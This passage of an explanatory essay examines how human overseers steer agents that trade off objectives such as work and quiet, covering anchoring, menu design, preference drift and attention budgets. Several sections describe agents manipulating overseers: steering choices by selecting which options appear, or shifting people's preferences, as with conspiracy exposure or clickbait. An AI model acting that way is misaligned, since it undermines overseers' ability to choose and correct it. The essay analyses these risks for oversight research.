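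The remedy in the last row, the best–worst trade-off, uses both sets of questions and finds the weights that contradict the answers least. It gave more balanced weights, but it is hard to say whether they were more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true preferences. A compromise between two sets of answers tends to fall between them whatever caused the disagreement. Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to anchoring, on the theory that people start from the worst level of an attribute and adjust too little. That is plausible, but the experiment varied which attribute people adjusted, not the level they started from.

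Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, tested the starting point more directly, with 320 people. They used midvalue splitting, in which a person names the level that divides a range into two equally valuable halves. For example, an analyst who wants the office manager's midpoint for quiet might begin by suggesting 30 or 80. In the experiment, the analyst's starting point could change people's value functions and therefore the total value of each option. Using a counter-anchor to offset the first one reduced the effect, as did not suggesting a starting value.

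Both experiments came from the same online questionnaire and shared many participants, so they are not independent confirmations. Together they still make it hard to argue that setting weights in advance protects people from anchoring. That approach does have one advantage, since an analyst can leave the starting value out of a question, while an overseer with a running agent always has one.

### The order of the questions

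*Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) uses "path dependence" to mean the effect of the route through a decision process on its outcome. The route includes how people frame the problem, the order in which they tackle its parts, and how an analyst collects their preferences.

The even swaps method shows how this can happen. To make options easier to compare, the user changes one score and judges what change in another would compensate for it. Suppose 30 points of quiet are worth 36 points of work to the manager, and losses count 1.25 times as much as gains. Before losses are given this extra weight, A (work 90, quiet 20) is slightly better than B (work 50, quiet 50).

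An analyst could start with A, raise its quiet from 20 to 50, and ask how much work the manager would give up in return. Giving up work feels like a loss, so the manager offers only about 29 points. That makes A equivalent to (61, 50), which beats B, so the manager picks A.

The analyst could instead start with B and lower its quiet from 50 to 20. The manager now loses quiet and wants 45 points of work to make up for it. That makes B equivalent to (95, 20), which beats A, so the manager picks B, even though neither the policies nor the manager has changed.

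*Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method* (Lahtinen and Hämäläinen, 2016) reports an experiment in which different paths systematically led to different choices. It attributes this to loss aversion and scale compatibility, two small biases that add up over successive swaps. Scale compatibility means that people give extra weight to the objective whose units they are answering in. If the manager always has to answer in points of work, work will seem more important than it is.

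Since the biases have a direction, a process can be arranged so that they partly cancel. *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases* (Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin, 2020) proposes rotating the reference point, adding an extra attribute to measure the others against, and restarting midway with fewer options, among other techniques. These don't require the person to try to be less biased or anyone to adjust the answers afterwards. The paper tests them in computer simulations, so it remains to be seen how well they work with people. For the cleaning agent, the software could ask about A and B from both directions and flag the comparison if the answers disagree.

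### Does a bad starting point help?

The NAUTILUS methods address loss aversion differently, by starting from a point so poor that every step is an improvement. In *NAUTILUS Navigator*, which covers one of these methods, Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues (2019) argue that choosing between trade-offs is stressful and that people become attached to good solutions they have already seen. Someone who starts from a poor point can therefore search "without the fear of anchoring".

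The argument about losses is sound within its limits, because at (20, 20) the manager has nothing to lose. The claim about anchoring is weaker, because people can anchor on a poor starting point too. Ruiz and colleagues themselves observe that people who first see a very unsatisfactory solution are likely to be more satisfied with a somewhat better one. This could make the search more pleasant, but it could also make people too easy to please, in which case the starting point would still influence their choice, through satisfaction instead of reluctance.

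Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate their method on an example problem but don't compare it with a method that starts elsewhere. In the experiment with students in Málaga, the researchers did not analyse which solutions people chose. The NAUTILUS methods are designed to reduce anchoring, but these studies don't show that they do. A simple test would start half of the participants at (20, 20) and half at a different poor point, such as (0, 20), and check whether their final choices differ.

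Avoiding losses during the search also doesn't prevent them afterwards. A manager who reaches B from below will still face a loss when they later consider moving to C.

### When an AI goes first

An agent that recommends a trade-off supplies an anchor, even if the recommendation is reasonable. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues asked 48 people with some knowledge of statistics to estimate the answers to two questions about data. Participants estimated each answer before and after seeing analyses that they were told came from an AI. They saw one analysis for one question and either three or nine for the other.

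All the analyses were defensible, but they gave different results, and the single analysis was always the one with the lowest or the highest. The researchers measured how far people moved towards it:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{result shown} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who first says 10, sees a result of 30 and settles on 25 has given that result a weight of 0.75. When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results 0.28 less weight on average, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results. But they spent over two minutes longer and reported more mental effort.

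Perhaps the most important result for oversight is that people rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked participants what they would try next, only six named a specific alternative model or variable. Letting overseers request other trade-offs is therefore not enough, because many won't know what to request.

The benefit found in the experiment is probably near its largest, because the single result was always an extreme one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also departed from their registered plan by removing outliers from the weight of advice. Showing several options can also influence the choice. The sets of three always contained the lowest, middle and highest results, and five participants described anchoring on the middle one. A manager who sees A, B and C might pick B because it looks moderate. The comparison between three and nine analyses was too uncertain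 to establish how many an overseer should see.

More time is another possible remedy. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, showed 47 people an AI's predictions of whether students would pass a course and asked them to make their own. In some cases the researchers secretly reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with these wrong predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25.

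The follow-up, with 479 people, was less encouraging. Its most useful cases are those where the AI was wrong and had low confidence:

| Group | Correct answers in those cases |
|---|---|
| No AI prediction, 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI prediction, about 18 seconds for every case | 36.4% |
| AI prediction, 25 seconds when its confidence was low | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence displayed | 43.8% |

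Extra time alone made almost no difference. Extra time together with the AI's stated confidence helped, but people who never saw the AI's prediction still did much better. No group saw the confidence without the extra time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the AI, because its correct predictions helped people as much as its wrong ones hurt them.

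This suggests asking overseers what they want before showing them what the agent recommends. The manager could first name a target for work and quiet, then see the nearest policies. But Rastogi and colleagues had correct answers to compare with, and a trade-off usually has none. The manager's first number can also become an anchor, especially if they guessed it without knowing which scores are possible.

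### The wording of a conversation

An interface that talks to the overseer can also influence the choice through its wording. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) ran a preregistered study in which 1,648 people chatted with a bot and then made a choice on an unrelated subject. Half of the chats were simple, with yes-or-no questions on topics such as music. In the more demanding half, people had to compare several artists, each described by reference to earlier ones, and remember the details of the last one.

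The demanding chat strengthened two of three framing effects, in which different wordings of the same choice lead to different decisions. On a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, the framing effect on a choice between a safe and a risky plan rose from 0.21 to 0.73. The effect of an environmental reminder on a choice between public transport and a car rose from 0.23 to 0.57, but the evidence for this increase is weaker because the plausible ranges overlap. The third effect, from giving a distance in minutes instead of miles, was not significant after either kind of chat.

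Among 1,100 people whose choices involved a status quo, mental load did not reliably change the preference for the option already in place (Pilli and Nallur, 2026, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*). One task was to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. After a simple chat, 14% chose a 60–40 split when the alternative was the current policy, 23% when neither option was, and 51% when the 60–40 split was the current policy. After a demanding chat, the figures were 16%, 20% and 47%. In a choice between investments, naming one as the current holding had no significant effect.

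These people had never lived with the budget they were defending, and a sentence saying which option was current was enough to sway many of them, though not in every task. So an overseer might favour policy A partly because the software labels it "current setting", and might judge it differently if the software described it as giving up 70 points of quiet instead of gaining 70 points of work. Designers can at least describe every option in the same terms. They could also hide which policy is running until the overseer has chosen, but that won't help much in an office where people can tell from the vacuum cleaner's noise.

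### Who chooses the menu?

All of these effects assume that the overseer can see the option they would want. Suppose the software shows the manager only three policies:

| Policy on the menu | Work | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 40 |

B looks like the quiet option. A manager who weights work at 0.3 and quiet at 0.7 compares totals of 41, 50 and 40, picks B and sees no reason to object, because C, which would have scored 69, is not on the menu. D is not a useful alternative, since B beats it on both scores, but including it may make B look like a clear winner.

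The manager chose freely and accurately, but the outcome still depended on whoever left out C. Suppose the menu has room for $k$ of the $n$ available policies, and the person who fills it knows how the overseer would rank them all. That person can get a policy chosen by listing it with $k-1$ policies the overseer likes less, so they can bring about any outcome except the overseer's $k-1$ least favourite. With a menu of three, the overseer is sure to get their first or second choice if there are four policies, but is sure only to avoid the worst two if there are 160.

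This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when an algorithm picks "representative" policies or an engineer drops C because it seems unproductive. Hämäläinen, Lahtinen and Virtanen (2024), in *Generating policy alternatives for decision making*, study the making of the list as a process with its own biases and path dependence. The risk is greatest when the agent proposes the options, because an agent that favours work could then steer the choice towards work without disobeying anyone.

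Yet some menus are necessary, because people can't compare 160 policies and a team may have good reason to offer only the ones it has tested. The overseer still needs a way to tell what the menu leaves out.

The simplest safeguard is to show the best available score on each objective beside the menu. A manager who sees that quiet can go up to 90 will wonder why the quietest option on the menu scores 50. But this doesn't catch every omission. If the menu contains A, C and D but not B, it still includes the best score on each objective. A manager who cares about the worse of the two scores would choose D, even though B is better than D on both.

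A second check measures how much the menu could cost. For each missing policy $h$, the software finds the menu option $s$ that comes closest to matching it, and reports the largest remaining shortfall:

$$\text{gap} = \max_{h}\; \min_{s}\; \max_i \,\bigl(V_i(h) - V_i(s)\bigr)$$

The menu of A, B and D leaves out C and has a gap of 40, because B, the closest match to C, falls 40 points short of it on quiet. The menu of A, C and D leaves out B and has a gap of 10, because D falls 10 points short of B on both scores. The menu of A, B and C leaves out D and has a gap of 0 or less, because B beats D on both scores. An organisation could require the gap to stay below an agreed limit and have someone other than the agent's developer calculate it from the full set of policies. Like any comparison of scores, the gap depends on the units and on the scores being accurate.

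When a team withholds a policy for safety reasons or because it is untested, the software can list it as unavailable and explain why. The manager then knows that a quieter policy exists and can ask for a test. Organisations can also check for anchoring by occasionally picking the default at random from the acceptable policies. If managers mostly keep whichever policy they start with, their recorded choices mainly reflect the defaults.

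## What happens when an overseer's preferences change?

Suppose the office manager has run policy A, the noisiest and most productive of the three, every day for a month. On Tuesday the manager picks C. The software records a changed answer, which could have any of five causes:

| Cause | What might have happened | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what is feasible | The manager had no idea that any policy reached 90 on quiet | Follow the new choice |
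| A new situation | Auditors are working in the building until Thursday | Follow it, and ask on Friday whether to go back |
| A real change of values | The manager now cares more about people's concentration | Follow it, within the manager's authority |
| Random error | The manager clicked on the wrong row | Check before switching |
| Influence by the agent | The agent showed C's best day next to A's worst | Show a fair comparison and ask again |

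A new situation doesn't necessarily mean that preferences have changed, since the manager may always have wanted quiet for visitors. It can also require an objective that the agent has no score for, and steering can't add that objective. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (Shavarani, Golabi and colleagues, 2024) mentions water systems that engineers designed to minimise construction costs and that now also have to limit flood damage.

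Influence is the hardest case because it can change what the overseer really wants. After a month of the agent's one-sided reports, the manager may sincerely want C and say so every time. Preference drift, a change over time in the trade-off a person wants, can therefore be genuine even when a steering method shouldn't automatically follow it.

### Is there a true trade-off to find?

Most elicitation methods assume that the manager already has a preference that good questions will reveal. Many decision researchers doubt this. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) summarises a tradition that includes Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, James Bettman, John Payne and Eric Johnson. On this view, people often form a preference while they answer, using the comparisons and wording they are given. The same person can express different preferences when choosing between options, rating them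 or pricing them.

Choosing can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran report that people often come to value the option they chose more and the one they rejected less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. For example, a manager who picks between two options at random may later favor the one they picked.

If preferences are constructed like this, a weight of 0.7 on work may not reflect a preference the manager already had. The earlier comparison between steering and fixed weights measured how far each choice was from the best setting, but a manager may, after some thought, accept a range of settings. Different answers within that range are equally correct.

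Some answers are still better than others. Choosing D over B is a mistake for anyone who cares about work and quiet, and a manager who knows that staff must be able to hear their phones has a good reason to rule out A. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish passing wants from goals, commitments and values, which tend to last longer. So an overseer's limits may be fairly stable even if their preference between two acceptable policies changes from day to day.

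### How stable are people's answers?

*Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (Cagni, Botti and colleagues, 2021) is consistent with this. Nine specialists at an Italian hospital rated 65 radiotherapy plans for 15 patients with throat cancer. They scored each plan from 1 to 7, where 1 and 2 meant unacceptable, and picked the most desirable improvement from five answers, which included better coverage of the tumour, a lower dose to the spinal cord and brainstem, and no change. Only two people, an oncologist and a physicist, rated all the plans again, at least a month later and without seeing their earlier answers.

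| Gave the same answer again | Oncologist | Physicist | Expected if answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 7 | 40.0% | 52.3% | 14.3% |
| Acceptable or not | 86.2% | 96.9% | 50% |
| Most desirable improvement | 28% | 46% | 20% |

The 50% figure makes the verdicts on acceptability look a little more stable than they were, because the typical rater rejected about 19% of plans, and two unrelated sets of ratings with that rejection rate would agree about 69% of the time. The verdicts were still much more stable than the requests for improvement. The oncologist's requests were barely more consistent than picking one of the five answers at random.

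The plans were identical both times, so a new situation can't explain the changes. Some of the changes may be harmless, because a plan can have two about equally serious faults and the rater could name only one. But an overseer who moves a slider is answering the same question about what to improve next. The results suggest that people may judge fairly reliably whether a policy is acceptable, but much less reliably which way to adjust it.

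The alternatives can affect even whether a rater finds a plan acceptable. The typical rater rejected 14.8% of the plans the hospital had used, although all of them met its strict clinical limits. Cagni and colleagues suggest that an adequate plan can look unacceptable next to a very good one.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied stability in a much larger group. They asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each, such as the number of dependent children and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 choices, and six of these came up twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

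On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated case about 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were more consistent when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient than when the facts were evenly split. This is a problem for steering, because choosing between policies on a Pareto front always involves a trade-off.

The researchers also fitted a model to each person's choices in each session, and found that some people relied on fewer facts over time. They may have grown tired, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone rarely show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

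Asking an overseer the same questions again can help separate slips from slower changes in preference. If the overseer reverses 10% of answers within one sitting and 25% over a month, slips probably don't explain the extra 15 percentage points. But these rates don't show whether the overseer learned something, changed their values or came under the agent's influence.

### How quickly should software forget?

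When an overseer picks a policy directly, the agent can just run it. Changing preferences become a problem when software learns from past choices, for example to set tomorrow's default, because it must determine how much an old choice still counts.

In the earlier Bayesian example, the manager's weight on work is either 0.3 or 0.7, and one choice of A over C raises the probability that it is 0.7 from 0.50 to 0.80. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of 0.7 by four, and each choice of C divides them by four. After five choices of A, the odds are 1,024 to 1. If the manager then starts choosing C, a learner that never discounts old choices needs five choices of C to return to even odds, and it would need a hundred if the manager had chosen A a hundred times.

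A second learner moves 10% of the way back to its starting belief between choices:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,p + 0.1 \times 0.5$$

| Choices so far | Probability of 0.7 without forgetting | Probability of 0.7 with 10% forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Five of A | 0.999 | 0.982 |
| Then one of C | 0.996 | 0.779 |
| Then two of C | 0.985 | 0.430 |
| Then three of C | 0.941 | 0.162 |
| Then five of C | 0.500 | 0.028 |

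The forgetful learner passes even odds after two choices of C, whether the manager has changed their mind or made two mistakes. In this model, a manager whose weight is still 0.7 picks C by mistake 20% of the time, and makes two mistakes in a row on average once in about 30 choices. With one choice per working day, the agent would wrongly change its default roughly every six weeks. Those mistakes would barely affect the learner that never forgets.

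No rate of forgetting avoids both problems, and the best rate depends on how often people really change and how often they make mistakes. *Controllable AI* (2026) summarises research on language models that supports some forgetting. When preferences drift, giving older data exponentially less weight limits how far the model falls short of the best it could have done, while a standard training method that weights all the data equally gets worse. Another option is to compare only answers given close together. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) does this with people who score an agent's behaviour as they watch it. It assumes that their standards may shift over a session but stay about the same for five seconds, so it compares scores only within five-second windows. It also ignores very small differences between scores.

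Software can also keep all of an overseer's past rankings until it detects a change in preferences. Shavarani and colleagues tested this with an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of solutions over many generations. A simulated decision maker ranked five solutions at each of nine points during the search, and its preferences changed at the third. One version of the algorithm kept all the rankings, one kept only the latest, and one discarded the old rankings only when it detected a change.

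Keeping only the latest ranking gave the worst final solutions however much the preferences changed, and even when they didn't change. Discarding earlier rankings when a change was detected gave the best solutions, and worked particularly well for large changes. So discarding information every round harms the results more than occasionally relying on outdated information, at least when there are only five solutions to rank each time.

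The detector reacts when an objective that the algorithm had been ignoring starts to matter. It might miss a manager's move from weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.7, because the manager still cares about the same two objectives. The simulated decision makers also followed a formula, so the test can't show how often human mistakes would trigger false alarms.

How quickly an agent should update after a correction depends on how reliable the correction is. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent that never uses feedback after acting can keep making mistakes for as long as it runs, even if preferences change only once. If it updates after its first mistake following each change, the number of mistakes grows only with the number of changes. But the proof assumes that the feedback identifies the right action. If a manager clicks on the wrong row by accident,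 an agent that updates immediately would learn the wrong preference.

An agent can also look for changes in preferences by experimenting. In a *PEARL* (2026) simulation, 75% of users changed their preferences over three rounds of training and then settled. A method that explored during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best. In an office, though, exploring means running policies that nobody asked for to see how people react. Asking the manager whether their preferences have changed would be less disruptive.

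### When the agent reads the overseer's reactions

The adaptive alignment proposal of Harland and colleagues avoids questions altogether by having the agent infer preferences from people's reactions. They suggest a formula for turning a reaction into a change in the priority of each objective $i$:

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\,\hat{\zeta}\,\bigl(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}\bigr) - \tau_i$$

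Here $\hat{\zeta}$ is the strength of the reaction, $\alpha_i$ scales the change and $\tau_i$ is a threshold that discounts small signals. Suppose a frown counts as −1, the ideal score is 90 on both objectives, $\alpha_i$ is 0.01 and $\tau_i$ is 0.1. If the agent is running A, which scores (90, 20), a frown raises the priority of quiet by 0.6 and lowers that of work by 0.1. This change makes sense if the manager frowned at the noise, but not if the manager was frowning at an annoying email.

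Under B, which scores (50, 50), the same frown raises both priorities by 0.3, so it doesn't indicate which objective to favor. The manager's frown shows only that something is wrong, and the formula attributes the problem to whichever objective is furthest from its ideal.

The proposal, which Harland and colleagues did not test, includes some sensible precautions. The agent can move to a neighbouring policy instead of jumping across the front, which people may find more stable, and it can store a separate profile for each user. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that corrects itself after a bad reaction always reacts late, and may need to repair the harm as well as change its behaviour.

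Harland, Dazeley and colleagues had tested a related idea a year earlier in *AI apology* (2023). They simulated a robot that collects rubbish in a living room, where a table and a cat are in the way. In both layouts, the robot had to either leave the table out of place or run over the cat's tail to finish the job. After training, the robot met simulated users who minded one of these outcomes, both or neither. When a user became upset, the robot looked for something it had just done wrong, apologised for it, and gave a higher priority to avoiding it.

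| What the user minded | Layout 1: apologies | Layout 1: accuracy | Layout 2: apologies | Layout 2: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The table | 345 | 94% | 12 | 24% |
| The cat | 86 | 9% | 78 | 99% |
| Both | 345 | 40% | 800 | 99% |

The 24% and 9% averages are too low because they include zeros for starting settings in which the robot never apologised. Without those settings, the averages would be 95% and about 19%. For users who cared about only one objective, the robot's behaviour on it improved significantly in both layouts.

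Accurate apologies didn't always lead to better behaviour. In layout 2, with a user who cared about both the cat and the table, the robot disturbed the cat in all 800 episodes and apologised every time. It had correctly identified the problem but kept choosing the policy that spared the table.

In layout 1, the robot often protected the table by giving up on clearing the rubbish. With users who minded only about the table, the share of runs in which the robot finished the job fell by 70 percentage points for four of the eight starting settings. These simulated users never objected, because they reacted only to the table. Harland and colleagues consider giving up desirable when the harm is serious enough, but a person who frowned about a table might be surprised that the robot had stopped cleaning.

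The test conditions were unusually easy because the robot could read the user's mood perfectly and only the robot's behaviour ever upset the user. A real agent would have to judge whether a face shows displeasure and whether its own behaviour is the cause.

Adaptive alignment is therefore closer to supervision by the agent than to steering. The agent makes all the decisions, while the overseer supplies evidence, perhaps without knowing it, and may never learn that other policies were available. The agent could return the decision to the overseer by proposing a switch ("You seemed bothered by the noise. Shall I change to C?") and waiting for an answer. This would bring back some of the effort that adaptive alignment was meant to save, but it could still reduce the number of questions.

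### When the agent changes what people want

An agent that tries to reduce people's disapproval can do so by behaving better or by making people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem by modeling a person's preferences as part of the situation, so that the agent's actions can change them. The same action can then be good by the person's old preferences and bad by their new ones.

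In their main example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates this, so the first exposure scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later exposure scores +100. If the system adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment, the total for exposing him is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. This is true even if the system reads Bob correctly throughout, because his later satisfaction is real.

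Shortening the period over which the system plans removes this incentive, but not all others like it. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks immediately and damages trust only later, so a system that plans one step ahead will choose it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences an agent should serve:

| What the agent serves | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | Making people easier to please can pay off |
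| Preferences at the end | Any influence is fine if the person ends up approving |
| Preferences at the start | People can't change their minds |
| Preferences as they would have developed without the agent | The agent can't help people improve on that development |
| Preferences at each moment, with all influence ruled out | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences about the next step only | The agent is less capable and may still use clickbait |
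| One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to decide which set is correct |
| Only what every version of the person would accept | Often nothing qualifies except inaction |

The last answer applies the Pareto front to a person's past, present and possible future selves. The agent may act only if every one of these selves would be at least as well off as with inaction. Suppose the office manager's weight on work could be 0.7 or 0.3, and leaving policy B in place counts as inaction. Switching to A would make the first version of the manager better off and the second worse off, and switching to C would do the reverse. The agent must therefore stay with B, even though neither version likes it best.

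Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often recommend inaction in practice. They consider influence on preferences normal and unavoidable, and propose limiting it instead. One limit concerns conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments. Another requires that the person, looking back at the end, doesn't reject what happened. They also separate what the agent does from how designers present the options, which helps establish who is responsible when a menu changes someone's mind.

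The test of looking back has a weakness, because the agent may have shaped the person who gives the verdict. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would approve in hindsight. The proposal therefore depends on its other limits, which require measuring preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran sketch what to control but don't test the proposal on people.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from individuals to societies, warning that systems that tie people strongly to their past preferences will fit a changing society less and less well. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when half of an office's staff are replaced and the agent still uses a trade-off that suited the previous staff.

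A steerable agent with a fixed set of policies has fewer opportunities to influence people than one that keeps learning from their reactions. But it can still influence them if it writes the explanations, recommends a default or chooses which options they see. An organisation could measure this by randomly assigning overseers to see either a plain table of scores or the agent's own presentation, then checking whether the two groups' preferences diverge over several months.

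### Should people be able to bind themselves?

People sometimes want an agent to ignore their later preferences. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. Ordering it would respect her freedom to change her mind, but would make her original request pointless.

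The case for holding Alice to her earlier request is that people often give too much weight to immediate rewards. Kanwal and Tran describe how someone who plans to wait for a better reward may take a smaller one once it is within reach. Alice foresaw this and asked to be protected from it. The manager who fixes a rule in January does the same, to resist temptation when an important client visits.

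The argument against holding overseers to their earlier preferences is that they may have known less when they formed them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to become a poet but would hate being one. An agent that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. An overseer who learns that a policy is harming people must be able to abandon it, despite any earlier promise.

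A delay can serve both purposes. The manager could decide in January that any policy scoring below 45 on quiet needs a day's notice, while a switch to a quieter policy takes effect at once. On the afternoon of the client's visit, the agent would refuse to run A. If the manager still wants A the next morning, the agent runs it. The delay filters out slips and passing temptations but lets lasting changes through, including any the agent caused. Someone who doesn't rely on the agent's reports should therefore review lasting changes. A second person could be allowed to waive the notice in an emergency.

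## Can a few overseers steer many agents whose behaviour is hard to check?

Waiting periods, repeated questions and second opinions take people's time, and an organisation that runs thousands of agents has little time for each. The students in Málaga took 813 to 966 seconds on average to work through one problem with three objectives, including the questionnaire. At that pace, an overseer could make 30 to 35 choices in eight hours without a break. An organisation whose agents needed 10,000 such choices a day would need about 300 overseers.

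Overseers would get faster with practice. The physicians who planned prostate treatment with sliders got down to about 7 minutes per plan. At that speed, each overseer could make nearly 70 choices a day and the number of overseers needed would fall to about 150, though few organisations could afford that many.

Extra objectives add to the work. The grid of weights in steps of 0.1 has 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. A person who spent ten minutes on each setting for six objectives would need about 500 hours, and would have to start again whenever the developer retrained the agent. A few overseers can therefore steer many agents only if most choices don't require their input.

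### When is a question worth asking?

*Value of Information* (2026) applies an old idea from decision theory to this problem. The agent works out how well it expects to do if it acts now, and how well it expects to do after hearing the answer to a question $q$, averaged over the possible answers $y$. The difference is the value of the question:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\pi)\mid y\bigr] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\pi)\bigr]$$

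The agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of asking.

Suppose again that the manager's weight on work is either 0.3 or 0.7, with equal odds. A and C each score 69 at one weight and 41 at the other, so acting at once scores 55 on average. If the agent first asks the manager one question and the answer is right 80% of the time, it can expect 0.8 × 69 + 0.2 × 41 = 63.4. Asking adds 8.4 points on average, so the agent should ask only if the interruption loses fewer points than that.

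Asking the same question a second time has no value under this formula. If the manager repeats the first answer, the agent's choice doesn't change. If the manager gives the opposite answer, the odds return to even and both policies are worth 55, so switching gains nothing. But a third question could break the tie, and following the majority of three answers would be worth 66.1. If each question took one point off the score, the agent would still do better to keep asking, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would stop after the first.

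A question can also be informative without changing which policy the agent should choose. Asking whether the weight is 0.7 or 0.9 would teach the agent something about the manager, but A is the best policy either way. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares, in an experiment, an agent that asks the most valuable question with one that asks the question it expects to learn most from. Messages carry no penalty up to a word budget, after which the penalty rises steadily to 1 at twice the budget. This discourages rambling, but how disruptive an interruption is probably depends more on what the overseer is doing than on the length of the message.

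Whether an agent should ask also depends on what other tasks need the overseer's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) examines several tasks that share one person. An agent that searches for missing information itself leaves the person free to help with other tasks, and an agent that asks can work on something else until the answer arrives. In this setting, the threshold for asking a question can't be fixed. If 500 questions a day are each worth more than 8.4 points and the overseer can answer 35, the threshold has to rise until only the 35 most valuable qualify. No single agent can set that threshold because it doesn't know what the others want to ask, so the organisation needs a common queue.

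The queue works only if agents can tell when they are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 16 agent systems audited 750 patient cases, answering questions such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and a rule decided which verdicts to pass to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to qualify at a reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews a day for an organisation handling 10,000 cases a day. Sonnet 5 probably needed fewer reviews because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes, which the accuracy figures don't show.

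### Choosing policies instead of cases

In the office example, the question to the manager was worth 8.4 points for a single day. If the manager's answer holds for 20 working days, the same question is worth 168 points, so a choice of policy deserves far more attention than a choice about one case.

The image-sharing site Pinterest uses its staff's attention this way. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site balances two objectives on its home feed: how often people save an image, and how often they see images in the context of related ones. For each request, the site scores roughly 2,000 candidate images with a weighted sum and shows the highest-scoring ones. The team allowed seven values for each of two weights and tried the 49 combinations at random on a small share of requests. A neural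 network then learned to predict, for each request, the chances of a save and of a related view under each combination. A single dial sets how much related views count relative to saves, and the software picks the combination for each request.

To see what the dial could do, the team swept it through 25 settings and estimated the results of each from seven days of past data. They dropped the dominated settings and picked three of the rest for a two-week live test, each on 1% of traffic. The table gives changes relative to the weights that Pinterest was using at the time:

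| Dial setting | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Related views, predicted | Related views, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% |
| 0.21 | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% |
| 0.24 | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% |

The predictions put the settings in the right order, so a manager who wanted more saves would have known which way to turn the dial. They were less reliable about size, and the predicted gain in related views at 0.21 turned into a tiny loss. (The team's rule was to test only settings that they expected to harm neither objective, but the prediction for 0.17 already included a loss.)

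The errors were larger when the team chose separate settings for different groups of users. For the least active users, the balanced setting was predicted to raise saves by 3.12% but lowered them by 1.42%. The team reports a correlation of 0.929 between predictions and results for this group, but it is based on three settings and only measures whether higher predictions go with higher results. A manager who relied on the predictions would have expected to gain on both objectives and would have lost on one. The live test is therefore worth running, even though it reduces the menu to three settings.

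The dial probably worked as well as it did because the software adapted to each request. Saves rose by 0.12% with the adaptive version, but fell by 0.24% when the team gave every request the same weights, set to the averages the adaptive version had used. In the earlier model of steering, an adaptive rule left less for the overseer to correct. Here, it leaves the overseer to choose only the overall balance, which nobody could derive from the data on a single request.

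The method applies the dial as a weighted sum of the two predictions, so it can miss settings like policy B. The team says one dial isn't enough for three or more goals, and suggests constraints or a few auditable settings instead. The method also optimises what people do straight away, not whether they come back next month.

### Limits first, then a dial

Constraints save the overseer's attention by reducing the number of choices. If an organisation has six objectives and turns four of them into hard limits, the overseer chooses among 11 settings for the remaining two instead of 3,003 for all six. In the office, requiring at least 45 for quiet rules out A and D and leaves the manager to choose between B and C.

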